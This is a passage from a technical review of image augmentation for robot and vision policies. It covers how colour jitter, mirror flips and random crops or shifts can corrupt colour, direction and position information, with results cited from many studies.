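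The narrow version succeeded only 45.0% of the time under the spotlight. Small changes in training did not prepare the robot for large ones in the workspace, which is the practical argument for wide jitter. When the researchers held brightness fixed as well as hue, success fell to 67.5% in normal light and 60.0% under the spotlight. Holding saturation fixed as well as hue gave 92.5% and 87.5%, close to ChromaGuard's 95.0% and 88.8%. On this robot, a designer could apparently have left out both hue and saturation jitter, the two adjustments that threaten colour identity, with little loss of success.

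### Red and pink

Fixing hue does not protect every colour distinction. Red and pink have similar hues and differ mainly in saturation and brightness, which ChromaGuard varies widely. It still outperformed no jitter when Watanabe and colleagues tested SmolVLA on choosing between a red and a pink object, with 40 trials per condition. The success rate was 65.0% without jitter, 50.0% with full jitter and 82.5% with hue fixed. Choosing the wrong object accounted for 13 failures without jitter, 15 with full jitter and 3 with hue fixed.

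A likely explanation is that both objects were in view. Multiplying their saturation by the same factor leaves the red object more saturated than the pink one, unless the factor is close to zero or so large that both reach the maximum. A policy can learn to treat the more vivid object as "red" and the paler one as "pink", and varied training images may even encourage it to compare the objects rather than memorize shades. Hue has no such simple ordering because it is circular, so after a random rotation neither object is consistently the "redder" one.

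If this explanation is right, the robot should have trouble when it has no second object for comparison. For example, if the correct action depends on whether a single object is red or pink, a change in saturation can make the two cases look alike. Even with both objects present, ChromaGuard's success rate fell to 72.5% under the spotlight, and all 11 failures involved the wrong object.

### Why most benchmarks miss the damage

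On LIBERO, jitter changed the success rate in normal light by less than two percentage points on two of the three task sets. On the third, LIBERO-10, the rate fell by eight points, more than chance would usually produce over 500 episodes, but this doesn't show that colour was the cause. Watanabe and colleagues observe that robots in standard benchmarks rarely have to tell objects of the same shape apart by colour. If every object has its own shape, a policy that ignores colour can score as well as one that uses it, however many episodes are run.

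*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found that vision-language-action models can do well on standard benchmarks while following instructions poorly, because they act on visual cues specific to a scene. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, a policy can recognize the scene and carry out the usual task without using the instruction. An ordinary success rate does not reveal this, but changing "red" to "blue" in the instruction while keeping the scene the same would.

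The same caution applies to earlier experiments on colour jitter. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, trained a real robot to pick up named objects and then changed its surroundings. Training with random changes of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, together with noise and blanked-out patches, improved performance on new table textures, which were among the hardest changes for the robot. The objects included a Pepsi can, a water bottle and a packet of Oreos, which a robot can tell apart by shape. They also included a blue and a green bag of chips, but only in two of the six tasks. A robot that chose between the bags at random would fail half the trials in those two tasks and lose about 17 points overall, but nobody could tell the cause from the average alone.

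Xie and colleagues also built Factor World, a simulated benchmark in which they could vary the surroundings one factor at a time. The colour changes again helped with new textures on objects, tables and backgrounds. However, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* that colour jitter reduced generalization overall in those experiments unless the training scenes varied very little. They therefore left it out of their main simulations, but adding it to random shifts in a separate test raised performance slightly. The simulated tasks in these studies, such as moving a block or opening a door, did not use colour to specify the goal, so the mixed results show how well jitter handles irrelevant variation but don't measure the harm when colour matters.

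Colour jitter involves a similar trade-off in video games. In *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ko and Ok (2021) trained agents on Procgen games with a single background and tested them separately on new backgrounds and new levels. Averaged over seven games, colour jitter raised scores on new backgrounds by 37% to 48% compared with plain PPO but lowered scores on new levels by 12% to 17%, depending on how it was applied. Ko and Ok had excluded games in which object colours carry important meaning, so these averages come from games where they expected jitter to be safe.

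Ko and Ok included Heist, a maze game in which coloured keys open locks of the same colour. Feeding the agent jittered images lowered its training score from 8.82 to 6.89, the largest proportional drop among the seven games. A hue shift recolours a key and its lock together, so the two still match, but the agent has to learn the match across many more colours. Greyscale conversion does remove hue, and using it during training lowered the score to between 5.51 and 6.53. These results are consistent with colour mattering in Heist, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of recolouring the keys and locks from the jitter's other changes to the image.

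Postponing the jitter avoided most of the loss. Ko and Ok first trained an agent on unaltered images. They then trained it to reproduce its own earlier outputs for both the original images and altered copies, which brought the score in Heist to 8.53. Including the original images makes the agent keep its earlier behaviour on them. As an extreme check, they also tested an augmentation that turned the whole image black. Using it during training cut the score in Heist from 9.2 to about 7, while using it afterwards left a score of 8.6. However, an agent can easily recognize a black image and treat it as a special case, which is harder with a hue-shifted scene.

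Recent work on robots has included more instructions that mention colour. *PokeVLA* (2026) presents a real robot following instructions with words such as "yellow", "rightmost" and "empty", along with maps of the model's attention on the requested object. These examples show that a vision-language-action model can act on colour words, but they do not compare training with and without jitter. The two-ball experiment remains the clearest evidence on that comparison.

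### Skipping jitter when the text names a colour

Fixing hue protects colour for every instruction, even when hue is irrelevant. *Augment the Pairs* (Yi, Uzkent and colleagues, 2023) uses a more selective method for phrase grounding, the task of drawing boxes around the objects a caption mentions. If the caption contains a colour word, the method leaves the image's colours alone. Otherwise it applies colour jitter as usual.

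They also considered deleting the colour word from the caption and jittering the image anyway, and explained why this can fail. Suppose a picture shows a red ball and a blue one, and the caption mentions only the red one. The training target then has a box around only the red ball. If the caption becomes "a ball", both balls fit the description, but a box around the blue one still counts as wrong.

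Adding only this selective jitter to a standard grounding model raised average precision, a measure of how accurately it finds the boxes, from 32.2 to 32.4 on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. On expressions that single out one object in a picture, it rose from 27.3 to 29.6. Yi and colleagues attribute the modest gains to the method skipping the roughly 49% of training captions that contain a colour word. Their results show that selective jitter is safe and somewhat useful, but they did not test ordinary colour jitter alongside it, so it is unclear how much damage the selective version prevents.

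Many robot instructions depend on colour without naming one, so a rule that turns off hue jitter only when an instruction contains a listed colour word would miss them. Examples are "pick the ripe tomato" and, when the bags differ mainly in colour, "take the jalapeño chips". A designer could extend the list, but only for cases they anticipate. Recolouring only the background in a simulator would avoid the problem, as long as the designer knows which objects an instruction might refer to.

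Holding hue fixed for all instructions requires no such list, and it did not measurably reduce success rates in the experiments of Watanabe and colleagues. On the task with a single red ball, where hue did not matter, SmolVLA's success rate under the spotlight was 67.5% both with and without hue shifts, and π0.5's was 77.5% in both cases. With 40 trials per condition, a difference of several points could have gone unnoticed, but any benefit from hue shifts was small compared with the 46-point drop they caused in SmolVLA's success rate when it had to choose a ball by colour.

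## Mirror flips and the meaning of left and right

A mirror flip changes the correct action in almost every robot task, because a hand that had to reach left must now reach right. Hue jitter, by contrast, does harm only when a task depends on colour. A designer can often correct the training target to match the flipped image, but the correction has several parts, and leaving one out makes the demonstration incorrect.

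### What has to change with the image

Take a robot whose camera sits on its midline, and let $x$ measure distance to the right, $y$ forward and $z$ up. Mirroring reverses $x$ and leaves the other two alone. With $M = \mathrm{diag}(-1, 1, 1)$, a position $p$ and a rotation $R$ become

$$p' = Mp, \qquad R' = MRM$$

The second formula uses $M$ twice because a single reflection would turn a right hand into a left one, and a second reflection makes the result an ordinary rotation again. Under this formula, turning left or right (yaw) and leaning sideways (roll) change sign, but nodding (pitch) does not.

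Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022), in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, applied this rule to a network that estimates how a robot's camera has moved between two frames. When they mirror the frames, "turn left" becomes "turn right", the sideways shift and turning angle change sign, and forward movement stays the same. They justify the flip by noting that architects often draw mirror-image floor plans, so the robot could encounter a mirrored room. They also flip frames at test time, convert the estimate back and average it with the estimate from the original frames. Flipping frames and reversing their order together raised navigation success by 2 percentage points when used in training and by another 3 when used at test time.

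Mirroring data from a two-armed robot requires more changes. *Green-VLA* (2026), which presents a vision-language-action model for a humanoid robot, flips the images from the head camera and both wrist cameras, then swaps the two wrist images. It also swaps the recorded joint angles of the left and right limbs, reverses the relevant yaw and roll components of the torso, neck and arms, and swaps "left" and "right" in the task text. For reversible tasks, such as passing an object from hand to hand, it also plays some recordings backwards. Together, mirroring and backward playback expand 48 hours of recordings to 167.

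Which joint angles change sign depends on the robot, since the positive direction of rotation may differ between the motors in its two arms. *RoboSTD* (2026), which mirrors skills from one arm to the other, therefore uses a separate set of signs for each robot. Its derivation assumes that the two arms are mirror images when every joint is at zero, so it doesn't cover a robot with two different arms.

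Mirror flips can also make training targets inconsistent if the camera's optical centre is not exactly in the middle of the image. *AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to follow written directions through simulated buildings. The policy predicts the pixel column $u$ where the next point on the route appears and the bearing $\theta$ of the route relative to the robot. Mirroring an image of width $W$ changes the column to $W-u$ and the bearing to $-\theta$. If the optical centre is $d$ pixels from the middle, the mirrored column is $2d$ pixels away from where the mirrored bearing points. The paper's images are 256 pixels wide and cover 90 degrees, so an offset of 5 pixels would cause an error of about 4.5 degrees near the centre. *AlphaNav* avoids the problem by generating only centred images.

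### Pushing the cup the wrong way

Suppose a demonstration shows a robot obeying the instruction "push the cup to the left". The gripper starts to the right of the cup and moves left, taking the cup with it. In the mirrored image the gripper is on the left of the cup. What the robot learns from this image depends on what else the designer changes:

| Changed along with the image | Resulting training example | Correct? |
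|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Told "left", the gripper moves left, away from the cup | No |
| Movement | Told "left", the gripper pushes the cup to the right | No |
| Words | Told "right", the gripper moves left, away from the cup | No |
| Movement and words | Told "right", the gripper pushes the cup to the right | Yes |

A robot that learned to move away from the cup would fail visibly in almost any test. Changing the movement but not the words is harder to notice, because the robot still pushes the cup competently. If the designer mirrors half the demonstrations this way, "left" is paired equally often with leftward and rightward pushes, so the word carries no information. The policy then has to guess the direction or base it on something else, such as which side of the cup the gripper is on. Hue shifts had the same effect with the two balls, which the robot handled well but chose between at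 chance level.

If the instruction were "push the cup off the table", changing the movement would be enough, because the flip makes no word in the instruction false.

### Wrong labels in video classification

A video classifier has no movements to correct, only class labels. Price and Damen (2019), in *Retro-Actions*, measured what happens when nobody corrects them. They used Something-Something, a set of 221,000 short clips of people handling objects, sorted into 174 classes. Flipping a clip leaves its class unchanged for 168 of these. The other six form pairs that exchange places, such as pushing something from left to right and from right to left. Price and Damen trained a network that classifies a clip from eight of its frames, and flipped clips with a probability of one half. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

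| Training | All classes | 168 unaffected classes | Six direction classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 49.45 | 48.31 | 74.42 |
| Flips, old labels kept | 49.38 | 49.75 | 41.46 |
| Flips, labels exchanged | 50.26 | 49.20 | 73.50 |

Flipping with the old labels lowered overall accuracy by 0.07 points compared with no augmentation, while flipping with exchanged labels raised it by 0.8 points. Judging from the overall accuracy, the six direction classes make up only about 4% of the validation clips, so their 33-point loss lowered the average by about 1.4 points. The other classes benefited from the extra variety, which raised the average by almost as much. With about 25,000 validation clips, chance can move overall accuracy by about 0.3 points. The 0.07-point drop could therefore be chance, and the 0.8-point gain is modest evidence of an improvement, but the loss in the direction classes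 is far too large to be chance.

With flips, the correct class was still among the network's top five predictions for 88.83% of the direction clips, compared with 90.49% without flips. The network could apparently still identify the movement but not reliably distinguish its direction.

Price and Damen call flipping clips while keeping the old labels a "default, yet incorrect" technique. It was automatic in the code for the network they used and for similar networks. Such code may also flip clips during testing and average the predictions, so they tested only on unflipped clips. Their own code had a loading error that mixed up time and colour channels. When they repeated some runs without the error, accuracy fell. They concluded that the error didn't affect their findings, but the repeated runs concentrated on reversed clips rather than flipped ones.

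On Jester, a set of 148,000 clips of hand gestures, keeping the original labels on flipped clips did much less harm. Accuracy on the six direction gestures fell from 90.18% to 86.89%, possibly because most people in the clips are right-handed, so a flipped clip shows what looks like a left hand. A network can then learn the wrong labels for left hands and still learn the correct ones for right hands. Swapping the labels and not flipping the direction gestures worked equally well, with overall accuracies of 95.01% and 95.00%.

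Handedness can also make flipped clips less useful for training, even when their labels are correct. Price and Damen removed one class from each pair of opposite-direction classes and trained the network to recognize it using only flipped clips of the other class. On Something-Something, the network recognized the missing classes with 71.70% accuracy, compared with 77.25% when it was trained on real examples. On Jester, its accuracy was 67.92%, compared with 90.34%, and the problem was with turning the hand clockwise and counterclockwise. A right hand turning clockwise shows its back and then its front, while a left hand shows them in the opposite order. The flipped clips were correctly labeled but showed the hand that was rarely used in the test clips.

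The researchers also developed a way to find which labels to swap. They ran flipped clips through a network trained on unflipped ones. If the network classified most flipped clips of one class as a second class, and vice versa, they treated the two as a pair. This method found the correct rule for 172 of the 174 classes, but for most classes the rule was to keep the label, and the researchers had tuned the thresholds to best match the known answers.

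A model trained on correct labels may still fail to distinguish directions of motion. Yeh, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) found in *TT-VidT* that several video models kept their original answer on 9% to 43% of clips after the motion changed to its mirror image or its reverse. This is a serious fault in any model that rewards a robot for moving something in the correct direction.

### When the network mirrors its own actions

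Keeping the recorded action when the image is flipped does even more harm if mirroring is built into the network. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) tested such a network in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*. Their Equivariant SAC, a version of the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm, has a policy built so that turning or mirroring the image turns or mirrors the robot's horizontal movements in the same way. It outperformed every ordinary method they compared it with on five simulated tasks, such as picking up a block and opening a drawer, even though the camera was tilted, so turning the image did not exactly match turning the scene.

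They then changed the simulator so that at each step it mirrored the image left to right with probability one half and, separately, top to bottom with the same probability. The correct action stayed the same. Equivariant SAC could "barely learn" after this change, while an ordinary convolutional network still learned a useful policy.

The built-in rule explains the failure. Suppose the robot should move 5 cm right and 3 cm forward. The target movement is the same for all four versions of the image, but the rule forces the network to reverse the sideways part in one version, the forward part in another and both in a third. As with the hand that ended up between the two balls, squared error is lowest at the average of the conflicting movements, which here is no horizontal movement. An ordinary network does not have to follow the rule. It still has to tell mirrored images from unmirrored ones,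 because a mirrored block on the left looks like a block on the right, but the robot arm and the tilted view presumably show which is which.

The reflections in this experiment were also present when the trained robot was at work, so the experiment did not test augmentation. However, an augmentation that flips images but leaves their actions unchanged creates the same contradictory pairs during training. Adding such an augmentation to a network with built-in mirroring would combine two incompatible assumptions.

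Rotating an image can also swap left and right. In another experiment, the same researchers showed a network two pictures of three toy ducks and asked how far the ducks had turned, in multiples of 45 degrees. In one version, the correct answer changed sign whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. Training an ordinary network on rotated copies of the pictures lowered its accuracy in this version, because rotation can change which duck is on the left. The same augmentation raised accuracy in the versions where left and right did not matter. Where they did matter, a network that ignores rotation entirely can score at most 62.5%, and its measured accuracy matched this limit. Such a network can get every case right for 0 and 180 degrees, which stay the same when their sign changes, but only half of the cases for the other six angles.

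### Skipping the flip or swapping the words

When an instruction mentions a side, a designer can either leave the image unflipped or change the words. *SIGMA* (Zhuang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an image-editing model that receives an original picture, an edited one and the editing instruction, and marks the region that changed. Training flipped both pictures and the correct marking together with a probability of one half, but left the instruction unchanged. An instruction to remove the cup on the left could therefore be paired with pictures in which the missing cup had been on the right.

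They checked four collections of training data and found that 5.7% of the instructions contained expressions that a flip could make false, so about 2.9% of training samples could have an instruction that didn't match its picture. They retrained the model without flipping the sensitive samples and compared its markings with those of human annotators on 1,500 picture pairs from each of two collections. The average F1 score, which measures overlap with the human markings, rose from 77.35 to 78.66 on the first collection and from 72.05 to 72.62 on the second. Scores improved for 10 of 11 types of edit on the first and 4 of 5 on the second, and fell by less than a point for background changes on both.

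These gains are consistent but small. The 16 categories are not independent confirmations, because they all compare the same two training policies, and differences between training runs could account for part of the gain. The small effect makes sense, since the model can usually find the edit by comparing the two pictures and uses the instruction only as a hint. A robot that has not yet touched a cup has no second picture to compare, so it depends more on the instruction.

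Skipping flips when an instruction depends on left or right is the same kind of rule as skipping colour jitter when a caption names a colour. Few examples go unflipped when few instructions are sensitive, as in SIGMA, but the rule would prevent flipping most of AlphaNav's data, because 50,496 of the 57,513 instructions used to train its policy contain a directional "left" or "right". Karim and colleagues therefore mirror half of the training examples, including the eight earlier frames that the policy keeps as its memory, and swap "left" and "right" in their instructions wherever the words indicate a direction. They leave "right" unchanged in phrases like "stop right before the door", where it means "immediately".

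They also leave compass words unchanged. In a mirrored building, the east wall is on the left of someone facing north, which is impossible in a real one. This is harmless unless the robot has a compass or the instruction combines the two ways of giving directions, as in "face north and turn right towards the east door".

As a check, the researchers applied the swap twice, which should restore the original text. It did for all but one of the directional instructions, which contained the misspelling "leFt" and came back with a lowercase "f". This test catches words that change in one direction but not back, but it does not show whether a word should have changed. For example, a rule that turned "right before the door" into "left before the door" would pass because the second swap would restore the original.

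The finished policy reaches its goal on 53.3% of routes through unfamiliar buildings. The researchers did not train a version that differed only in mirroring, so this success rate doesn't show how much the mirrored data helped. Swapping direction words at test time changed some of the first turns made by two simpler versions of the policy.

### What swapping words misses

Some instructions, such as "tighten the screw", depend on left and right without using either word. A standard screw tightens clockwise, but a mirrored demonstration shows the hand turning counterclockwise, which would loosen a real screw. The thread is usually out of sight, so a mirrored screw looks like an ordinary one even though it must be turned the opposite way. Jar lids and many taps have the same problem. "Turn the dial clockwise" can be corrected by swapping "clockwise" for "counterclockwise", but a rule that looks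 only for "left" and "right" will miss it.

Mirroring causes the same problem in driving data. Mirrored footage from a country that drives on the right shows a car keeping to the left. If the designer also reverses the steering, the example is plausible for Britain or Japan but wrong for the country where the car will operate. On an empty, symmetrical road, the policy would have no visual evidence of which rule to follow.

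Mirror flips also cause problems for printed text. A robot that has to fetch the bottle labelled "salt" would see the word backwards in half its training images and needlessly learn to read both forms. Single letters can be worse, because a mirrored "b" looks like a "d". If the instruction is to put something in bin b, a mirrored image can show the robot putting it in what looks like bin d. An arrow on a sign does not cause this problem, because the arrow, the route and the correct turn all reverse together.

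Some tools are made for one hand. Ordinary scissors cut well in the right hand because of how the blades overlap. If a recording of someone using them is mirrored, it shows a left hand using left-handed scissors. A robot that copied the mirrored recording with ordinary scissors might cut badly, even though every movement and every word had been mirrored correctly. The false assumption here is that the mirrored tool will be available.

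Rooms and robots are rarely symmetrical either, but that need not make flips harmful. A robot that will work in only one kitchen will never see that kitchen mirrored. The policy can tell the mirrored kitchen from the real one because the fridge, sink and window all change sides together, and the extra examples may still teach it useful movements. *MirrorDuo* (2026), which mirrors camera images together with the robot's recorded pose and actions, supports this view. Combined with simple methods for handling visual variation, its policies worked in mirrored set-ups with little or no extra data from the opposite side, and they tolerated asymmetries in the robot's appearance and in table textures. However, these asymmetries changed how the scene looked without changing which action was correct, unlike the thread of a screw, which determines the direction to turn it.

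A designer can also give the model an extra input that identifies mirrored examples, as *REKI* does by adding a label to mirrored instructions. *REKI* mirrors half of the samples in several training runs and evaluates the policy only on unmirrored scenes. With the label, a demonstration of a screw turning the wrong way no longer contradicts a correct one, because the two inputs differ. The policy can learn how to approach a screw from both kinds of demonstration and which way to turn it from the unlabelled ones alone. But nothing forces the policy to use the label, and if most training tasks work equally well in a mirror, training puts little pressure on it to learn what the label means for screws.

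## Crops and shifts: lost edges and lost positions

A random crop can remove an object near the edge of the image, such as a cup that a robot has to fetch. Even when every object stays in view, the crop can make an object's absolute position in the image unreliable. This is a problem for a robot that has to put the cup down in one of two unmarked places on a bare table, because it needs to know where in the image those places are.

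### How often the edge survives

In CURL, Srinivas and colleagues render each image at 100 by 100 pixels and cut out an 84 by 84 window, which keeps about 71% of the area. This is mild compared with image classification, where a training crop may keep as little as 8% of a picture.

The window can start at 17 horizontal positions, from 0 to 16 pixels from the left border. Take a column of pixels with $d$ other columns between it and the nearest side. If all starting positions are equally likely, the column survives with probability

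$$\frac{d+1}{17}$$

as long as $d$ is below 16, and columns further in always survive. The outermost column therefore appears in 1 training image in 17. A corner pixel needs the right starting position both horizontally and vertically, so it appears in 1 image in 289. An object 6 pixels wide that touches the left border stays whole at only one of the 17 positions and disappears completely at 11 of them.

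The code printed in the CURL paper differs slightly from this calculation. It draws the starting position with a function that excludes the upper limit, so the window never starts at 16 and has 16 possible positions along each axis. The leftmost column survives 1 time in 16 and the rightmost never does. One corner survives 1 time in 256, and the other three never do. The slip has little practical effect because the crop loses one extra line of pixels on each of two sides.

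DrQ shifts images instead. Its published code (Yarats, Kostrikov and Fergus, 2020) pads an 84×84-pixel image by 4 pixels on every side, repeating the border pixels, and cuts an 84×84-pixel window out of the result. Of the window's 9 possible horizontal positions, 5 include a given outermost column of the original image. With padding of $p$ pixels, the share is $(p+1)/(2p+1)$, which stays above one half for any $p$.

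| | CURL, 17 positions | CURL, code as printed | DrQ, 9 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftmost column survives | 1 in 17 | 1 in 16 | 5 in 9 |
| Rightmost column survives | 1 in 17 | never | 5 in 9 |
| Top left corner survives | 1 in 289 | 1 in 256 | 25 in 81 |
| Columns that always survive | 68 of 100 | 69 of 100 | 76 of 84 |
| Columns discarded at evaluation | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The DrQ figures assume that the library function picks each of the nine window positions with equal probability. Padding also changes how objects at the border look. Shifting the image toward the border can cut the 6-pixel object to as few as 2 pixels wide, while shifting it away repeats the object's outermost column up to four times, making it look up to 10 pixels wide. A policy can still detect that something is there, but it can't rely on the apparent size.

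### What the trained policy can see

The last row of the table matters most. When Srinivas and colleagues evaluate a trained agent, they always use the central 84-pixel window, which discards the outer 8 pixels on every side. DrQ's evaluation code passes the whole image to the agent.

Two scenes that differ only in the border CURL discards are a collision, because the agent receives the same image for both. If the requested object is equally likely to be in the left or right margin, and nothing else in view shows which, the agent will go to the wrong side half the time. Seeing the margins in some training images doesn't help the agent, because it never sees them again. The area inside the central window is much safer, since even its outermost columns were visible in 9 of 17 training crop positions.

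Contrastive learning makes the margins even less useful to the encoder. The outermost column appears in both of CURL's independent crops of an observation only 1 time in 289, so a detail there almost never helps the encoder match the two crops.

CURL's Atari results are weak evidence against the concern that crops remove important objects near the edges. In Breakout the player moves a paddle near the bottom of the screen, and in Pong the paddles are near the left and right sides. CURL, trained with random crops, scored 4.9 in Breakout, compared with 1.9 for the algorithm it builds on, and −16.5 in Pong, compared with −19.3. The crops evidently did not make these games unplayable. But CURL also adds a contrastive loss to that algorithm, and all four scores are far below the human scores of 30.5 in Breakout and 14.6 in Pong, so moderate harm from cropping could easily go unnoticed.

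### When absolute position matters

Shifting an image moves everything in it by the same amount, so distances between objects do not change, just as a hue shift preserves the difference in hue between two balls. If the robot's gripper is in view, the policy can steer by the distance from the gripper to the cup, regardless of where either one is in the frame. A table edge or a mark on the floor also helps, since it shows how far the image has moved.

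Suppose an overhead camera sees a bare table with a single block in one of two slots. The slots call for different actions and are 6 pixels apart in CURL's 100-pixel image. For each slot, the block can appear at 17 places in the cropped image, and the two slots share 11 of them. If the slots are equally common, even the best policy picks the wrong action in 11 of 34 cropped images, or 32%. In DrQ's smaller image, the same slots are about 5 pixels apart and share only 4 of 9 places, so the lowest possible error is 4 in 18, or 22%.

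The two methods differ more on unaltered images. With CURL's crop, a block in the left slot of the central window looks exactly like a block in the right slot of a window that starts 6 pixels further along, so training does not favor either answer. DrQ shifts the image by at most 4 pixels, so a block 5 pixels away cannot appear where an unshifted block would, and a policy that fits its training data well would still tell the slots apart.

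The problem is milder if the block can be anywhere on the table and the policy has to predict its coordinates. For a block seen at a given place in the crop, the true position is equally likely to be left or right of the average, so a policy that learns the average is about right when it later sees the central window. The missing crop position in CURL's printed code would bias the estimate by half a pixel. Shifts do the most damage to position information when there are only a few possible answers, they are close together, and their consequences are very different.

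If the camera never moves, a pixel's location reliably indicates a place on the table, so shifts train the policy to rely less on useful information. If people sometimes knock the camera, the location was never reliable, and a policy that depended on it would fail after the first knock.

When a policy outputs a pixel to reach for, cropping the image requires subtracting the crop's starting position from the target pixel, just as mirroring the image requires mirroring the target. A policy that outputs joint movements needs no such correction, because moving the camera slightly does not change which joint movements are correct.

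Srinivas and colleagues give their agent three or four consecutive frames at once so that it can judge speed, and they crop all of them at the same place to preserve that information. If they chose a new crop position for each frame, a stationary ball could seem to jump by as much as 16 pixels from one frame to the next.

### Why small shifts help all the same

Small shifts produce large gains despite these drawbacks. Klee, Walters and Platt, in *Understanding the Mechanism behind Data Augmentation's Success on Image-based RL*, point out two problems with the obvious explanation that the agent learns to recognize objects in new places. First, in the control tasks where the gains are best known, the body is already at the centre of every image. Second, the encoder is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, so shifting its input already shifts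 its output by roughly the same amount.

The researchers trained Soft Actor-Critic agents with and without random crops, using the same 100- and 84-pixel sizes as CURL. On a task where an arm reaches for a target, they then compared the encoder's outputs before and after shifting the images by 1 to 4 pixels. Training with crops had made the last layer more equivariant to shifts and also much more invariant to them. Both properties can increase together, though they seem to conflict, if the output varies smoothly across positions, because shifting a smooth pattern slightly hardly changes it. Maps of the last layer's activity did look smoother after training with crops.

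The layers that choose actions flatten the encoder's output into one long list and give every entry its own weight. If a feature is a sharp spike, moving it by one cell sends it to a different weight, which may have learned something quite different. The hypothesis is that smoothness helps because a broad hump gives neighbouring weights similar values, which makes learning easier.

Klee and colleagues tested this explanation by making the output smooth in other ways. They blurred it, randomly deleted most of it during training (dropout), or added a penalty for abrupt changes. Blurring and dropout did about as well as random crops in some of the three tasks but not all. The researchers conclude that smoothness alone cannot explain why the augmentation works, and that the reason is not yet fully understood. They also note that a smoother output makes the network less precise about where things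 are. This may not matter for a walking figure, but a robot inserting a plug needs that precision.

### Atari games that shifts helped and hurt

In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2021) found an early sign that the balance of benefit and harm varies between tasks. They trained an encoder to match each observation with one from a few moments later, after shifting both at random by up to 4 pixels. They then froze the encoder and trained an agent on its output. The shifts helped in every group of environments tested, including three-dimensional mazes, but within the Atari group they helped in some games and hurt in others.

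The paper names only Gravitar as a game that was hurt, and gives no cause. The player steers a small spaceship against the pull of gravity, so less precise position information is a plausible explanation, but the paper doesn't test it. The researchers then shifted each image with a probability of 0.1 instead of always. This removed most of the harm in Gravitar and kept some benefit in other games, so they used it for all their main Atari experiments. At that rate, the outermost column remains in about 96% of training images, and nine in ten images show every object in its true place. The rate is a compromise between games, and a designer who cared about only one game could probably do better by tuning the rate for it.

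Shifts can also direct an encoder toward the right object. In Breakout, an encoder trained without shifts responded mainly to the paddle. One trained with both shifts and runs of consecutive frames responded most strongly near the ball, as did an agent trained on the reward. Because the two encoders differed in both respects, the comparison does not show how much the shifts contributed.

Stooke and colleagues found another limit when they tried to save memory by storing the encoder's output and shifting that instead of the image. Shifting it by even one cell hurt performance. In their control tasks the encoder reduces the image eightfold in each direction, so one cell corresponds to 8 pixels. They recovered the performance by shifting the output by at most half a cell, equivalent to 4 pixels, and interpolating between neighbouring cells. This matches the size of the shift that had worked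 on the images.

### Counting, distance and location

Outside reinforcement learning, some designers decide task by task whether to crop. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer et al., 2019) adapted one large pretrained image network to more than 20 tasks with a nearly fixed recipe. By default, the recipe resizes each training image, then randomly crops and mirrors it. It resizes smaller images to 160 × 160 pixels and crops them to 128 × 128, and resizes larger ones to 448 × 448 and crops them to 384 × 384.

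Cropping was switched off for five tasks. In Clevr-count, the network counts simple solids in a rendered scene, and a crop that removes one of seven solids leaves the label at seven. Clevr-distance and KITTI-distance ask how far away an object is, the latter in photographs taken from a car. If the crop cuts out that object, the label gives the distance to something no longer in the picture. In dSprites-location, the network reports where a small shape is, and a crop makes the label wrong even when the whole shape remains visible. The fifth task, DMLab, uses views from a three-dimensional maze.

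Kolesnikov and colleagues switched off mirror flips for a different set of tasks than crops. They kept flips for the counting task, since a mirrored scene contains the same number of objects, and switched them off for dSprites-orientation, where they kept crops. Location is the only task on which they used neither. They based both lists on what the labels mean, so the lists reflect expert judgement about which transforms are safe and don't measure how much an unsafe one reduces accuracy.

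### Why an encoder cannot absorb a shift

Colour changes and shifts also affect a network in different places. Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024), in *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, found this when an earlier method, SVEA, failed. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward, on top of one shared encoder. SVEA shows altered images only to the critic. This is meant to teach the encoder to give the same output for the altered and original images, so that the actor never needs to see the altered ones.

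An encoder can learn to compensate for changes of colour, because a convolutional filter can weight the colour channels so that a recoloured object produces the same response in the same cell of the feature map. But a shift moves the response to a different cell, and a rotation rearranges the whole grid, so the actor receives an input unlike any in its training, however good the encoder is. When Almuzairee and colleagues trained SVEA on both kinds of change, its actions varied much more under shifts and rotations than under changes of colour.

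The paper's method, SADA, therefore trains the actor on altered images too. The critic evaluates the actor's choice from the original image, which keeps the estimate of future reward stable. Trained with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 180 degrees and several colour changes, SADA outperformed the earlier methods by 77% overall on a benchmark with altered colours, backgrounds and camera positions. A version that altered only the actor's images performed well under shifts and rotations but less well with new colours, which fits the idea that spatial and colour changes need different treatment.

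Almuzairee and colleagues state the limit more strongly than Klee and colleagues' measurements suggest, since the encoders Klee and colleagues tested did become more invariant to shifts of 1 to 4 pixels. The two findings are compatible because smoothing can hide a shift of a few pixels, but hiding a 16-pixel shift in an 84-pixel image would take so much smoothing that little information about position would remain. SADA applies small shifts to every image and treats the shifted images as unaltered.

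A convolutional encoder can discard colour entirely, but it has more trouble discarding position, which remains in the layout of its output. A policy that has learned to ignore position may therefore need only its later layers retrained. Objects cut off at the border, however, are missing from the actor's input. SADA's critic still receives them in the original image, so it can reward the actor for responding to objects absent from that input.

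### Missing evidence from robots

Random crops are still used for robot policies, but experiments rarely isolate any harm they cause. The 2026 work on saliency-guided augmentation, for example, cannot show whether cropping itself hurts performance, because even its baseline uses crops. Neither that work nor the control-task experiments behind most of the reported gains compared success with and without crops when the requested object was near the border.

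The case for harm at the edge therefore rests on arithmetic. That is enough when a policy never receives the edge pixels at evaluation, as in CURL, because no training can make the policy respond to them. It is much weaker evidence of harm when a policy trains on crops and then works from the full image, because the policy has seen objects at the border, though rarely, and may recognize them from their appearance elsewhere in the frame.

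## Randomized textures and object colours in simulation

A simulator builds a scene from separate objects, so it can recolour each one without changing the rest. Randomizing each colour independently removes the difference in hue between a red ball and a blue one, which a hue shift of the whole image would preserve. A policy can then only guess which ball was originally red.

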